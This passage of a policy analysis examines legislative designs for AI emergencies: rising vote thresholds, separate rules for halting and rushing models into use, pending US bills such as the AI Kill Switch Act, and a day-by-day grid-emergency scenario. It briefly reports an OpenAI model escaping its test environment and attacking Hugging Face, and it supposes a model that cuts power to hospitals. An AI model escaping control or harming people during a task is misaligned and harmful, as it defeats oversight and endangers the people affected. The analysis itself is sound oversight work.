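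The clause is also largely untried, since the EU has been postponing the high-risk rules that it would suspend.

### Ackerman's rising thresholds

Ackerman's proposal includes the fixed end date that Article 46 lacks. The executive could act alone for about a week while the legislature met. After that, the emergency would lapse unless legislators voted every two months to continue it, with a larger majority required each time.

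| Period | Votes needed in a 100-seat chamber | Members who could end it | Opposition votes needed by a governing party with 55 seats |
|---|---|---|---|
| First two months | 51 | 50 | 0 |
| Next two months | 60 | 41 | 5 |
| Next two months | 70 | 31 | 15 |
| Each later two months | 80 | 21 | 25 |

This reverses the American arrangement, in which opponents of an emergency need the votes to end it. South Africa's constitution has a milder version. An emergency there lapses after 21 days unless the National Assembly extends it. The first extension needs a majority of the Assembly's members, and later ones need 60 percent.

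Even high voting thresholds may not stop a frightened legislature from extending emergency powers. France's National Assembly extended the state of emergency by 551 votes to 6 in November 2015, and by 288 to 32 in December 2016. The later vote won 90 percent of the votes cast, enough to pass Ackerman's highest threshold, but only about half of the assembly's 577 members voted for it. It would have failed if the threshold had been a share of all members, which is how the thresholds should be set.

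The escalator would suit a suspension of AI testing fairly well, because it puts the burden on those who want to continue without tests. It would work badly if legislators had to vote without knowing the suspension's effects, so an evaluator with security clearance should report to them before each vote. In a technological race lasting years, 21 members could end a measure that the other 79 thought necessary. Congress could not fully bind itself, since a later majority could repeal the thresholds with the president's signature.

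### Stopping a model and rushing one into use

If the escalator applied to every emergency measure, 21 members could also put a dangerous model back on the market after six months. Designs that block fast action generally have this problem. In July 2026 an OpenAI model broke out of its test environment and attacked Hugging Face, another AI company. A government facing a worse escape would need to shut a model down within hours.

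In the invented example used earlier, a failure costs $20 billion and each day without the model costs $10 million. A 14-day halt would cost $140 million, which is worthwhile if it prevents a failure that had at least a 0.7 percent chance of happening. A 180-day halt would cost $1.8 billion, so the chance would have to be at least 9 percent. Officials can therefore reasonably stop a model for two weeks on weak evidence, but not for six months.

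Halting a model and rushing one into use need separate rules because they carry different risks. If a halt turns out to be mistaken, lifting it restores the service, though it does not make up for the losses. A faulty model rushed into use may cause irreversible damage before it is withdrawn.

| | Fast power to halt | Fast power to deploy |
|---|---|---|
| Who may act at first | One named official | One named official, for one stated task |
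| What must happen immediately | The company receives the evidence in writing | A cleared evaluator starts a short test, and the company stores the model version |
| What happens after 14 days | A judge must confirm the halt, using evidence from a separate tester | Use ends unless the official answers the test results in writing |
| Main danger | Officials punish a company or protect its rival | A faulty model causes harm before anyone can withdraw it |

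A halt does not always improve safety. The June controls took Fable 5 away from everyone, including people who might have used it to repair software. Officials can also use a halt as leverage, as Anthropic's promises to the government during those controls suggest. A statute should forbid officials to lift a halt in exchange for concessions unrelated to the danger.

Anthropic's draft bill would put tighter limits on the power to halt a model. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) says that officials could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping control. This threshold would make it harder to stop a model for political reasons, but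 Hashim's *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (2026) argues that it could make blocking a dangerous release harder than it is today. Anthropic also has an obvious interest in a high threshold. A lower threshold for the first 14 days of a halt, and one close to Anthropic's after that, would address much of both concerns.

### The bills before Congress

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 4 December 2026) compares three broad proposals from members of Congress for frontier models. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. Narrower proposals deal with shutdown orders, the Defense Production Act and military AI.

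| Proposal | Who would check | Fast power | Weakness in a crisis |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside companies | The commerce secretary could order halts almost immediately | Most other measures would start after 18 months |
| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organizations | No advanced model could go on release without approval | Officials could approve or delay models for political reasons |
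| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Independent verification organizations | The government could block dangerous models | No binding federal safety standards |
| AI Kill Switch Act | CISA would write the rules | Homeland Security could order a shutdown | CISA would decide later which models and incidents count |
| Changes to the DPA | Congress, through reports | Priority orders only in a declared emergency or disaster | The president could waive regulations to buy critical technology faster |
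| Limits in the annual defense bill | Congress, by setting rules for the Pentagon | None | The bill stalled in the Senate |

The SAFE AI draft gives evaluators the best access, since a company could not shut out an on-site tester by canceling an account. Its sponsors also promise due process and describe the halting power as targeted at serious and immediate danger (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). But government evaluators would work for the same executive branch that might want the model quickly.

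Private verifiers are less directly under the president's control, though companies might choose lenient ones. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, an essay on the FRONTIER Act as introduced in July, describes a yearly GAO check on auditors' independence, which would partly address that concern. That version of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) excluded lawful federal activity from its definition of risk, as California's SB 53 does.

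The AI Kill Switch Act would require developers of the most powerful systems to be able to throttle, suspend or shut them down. It would impose fines of up to $2 million a day for lacking that ability and $20 million a day for defying a shutdown order, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). Senator John Kennedy announced a kill-switch bill in September, but *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that senators did not expect it to advance.

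Changes to the Defense Production Act could help or hurt oversight. The U.S. House of Representatives' *DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) would limit control over the general distribution of a material in the civilian market to one year, plus 180 days if the president reports to Congress that an extension is essential. An order for one AI model would probably not count as such control. The bill would also let the president waive "relevant regulations" to speed up the purchase of critical technologies. If AI counts as a critical technology, officials could waive testing rules set only by regulation, but not those set by statute. In June, Representative Warren Davidson proposed adding the same provisions to the annual defense bill in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to the Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026).

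The defense bill is also the most direct way to regulate military AI. In *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* (2026), the Center for American Progress urged Congress to use the bill to protect safety, ethics and legal compliance. Oversight provisions are more likely to become law in a defense bill than in a separate AI bill, because presidents need the defense bill much more. The reactor safety committee won its statutory protection in a similar way.

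Any of these bills that has not passed by 3 January 2027 will lapse with this Congress and have to be reintroduced. The White House's Super Intelligence Force has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors, according to Hashim and colleagues. This requirement could produce useful audits much sooner than a statute would, but a president could drop it just as quickly.

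### One emergency on three dates

Suppose the grid case happens in the United States. The president declares a national emergency, and the Pentagon orders the company to deliver its unfinished model under the Defense Production Act, which Congress has renewed. The Pentagon then classifies the version it receives. The company protests but complies.

The alternative in the table assumes that Congress had already passed four measures: a right of access for a federal testing office, advance clearances for evaluators and committee staff, a duty to keep records, and Ackerman's votes on any suspension of testing.

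| Date | Access under present law | Who must answer under present law | Access with the new designs | Who must answer with the new designs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day 1 | Cleared company staff and military users; CAISI only if the company and officials agree | The president must name the emergency statutes he is using; nobody has to explain the skipped tests | The testing office, cleared evaluators and committee staff of both parties | The official who signed the decision to skip the tests |
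| Day 30 | The same people, plus the inspector general and any committee that obtains a briefing | Officials answer questions if a committee presses them | The same overseers, now with test results | The official must fix the faults or explain in writing why not |
| Day 180 | Much the same; GAO can audit if records survive | Each house is supposed to consider ending the emergency | GAO has the stored version, the logs and the signed decision | Supporters of the suspension must have found 70 votes in a 100-seat chamber |

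The military gets the model on day 1 under both present law and the new designs. Under the new designs, a seven-day test begins at once and committee staff learn which tests the Pentagon skipped. Under present law, outside evaluators such as METR can no longer examine the version in use.

By day 30 the evaluators have finished both the seven-day test and the full test. Suppose they found that the model sometimes cuts power to hospitals when it balances the load. The signing official could keep using the model with a human approving each such command, but would have to record that choice. Under current law, the Pentagon's test office might find the same fault, but only if the rushed purchase were on its oversight list.

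The National Emergencies Act already requires each house to meet within six months to consider a vote on ending an emergency, though Congress has mostly ignored that duty. The president must also report emergency spending within 90 days after the first six months. This would entitle Congress to learn what the emergency had cost, but not necessarily whether the AI model had worked.

The new designs could not physically force the Pentagon to admit the evaluators if it refused on day 1. But the Pentagon would be breaching a specific legal duty that a judge could enforce, and members of Congress would know about the refusal before their first vote, around day 7.
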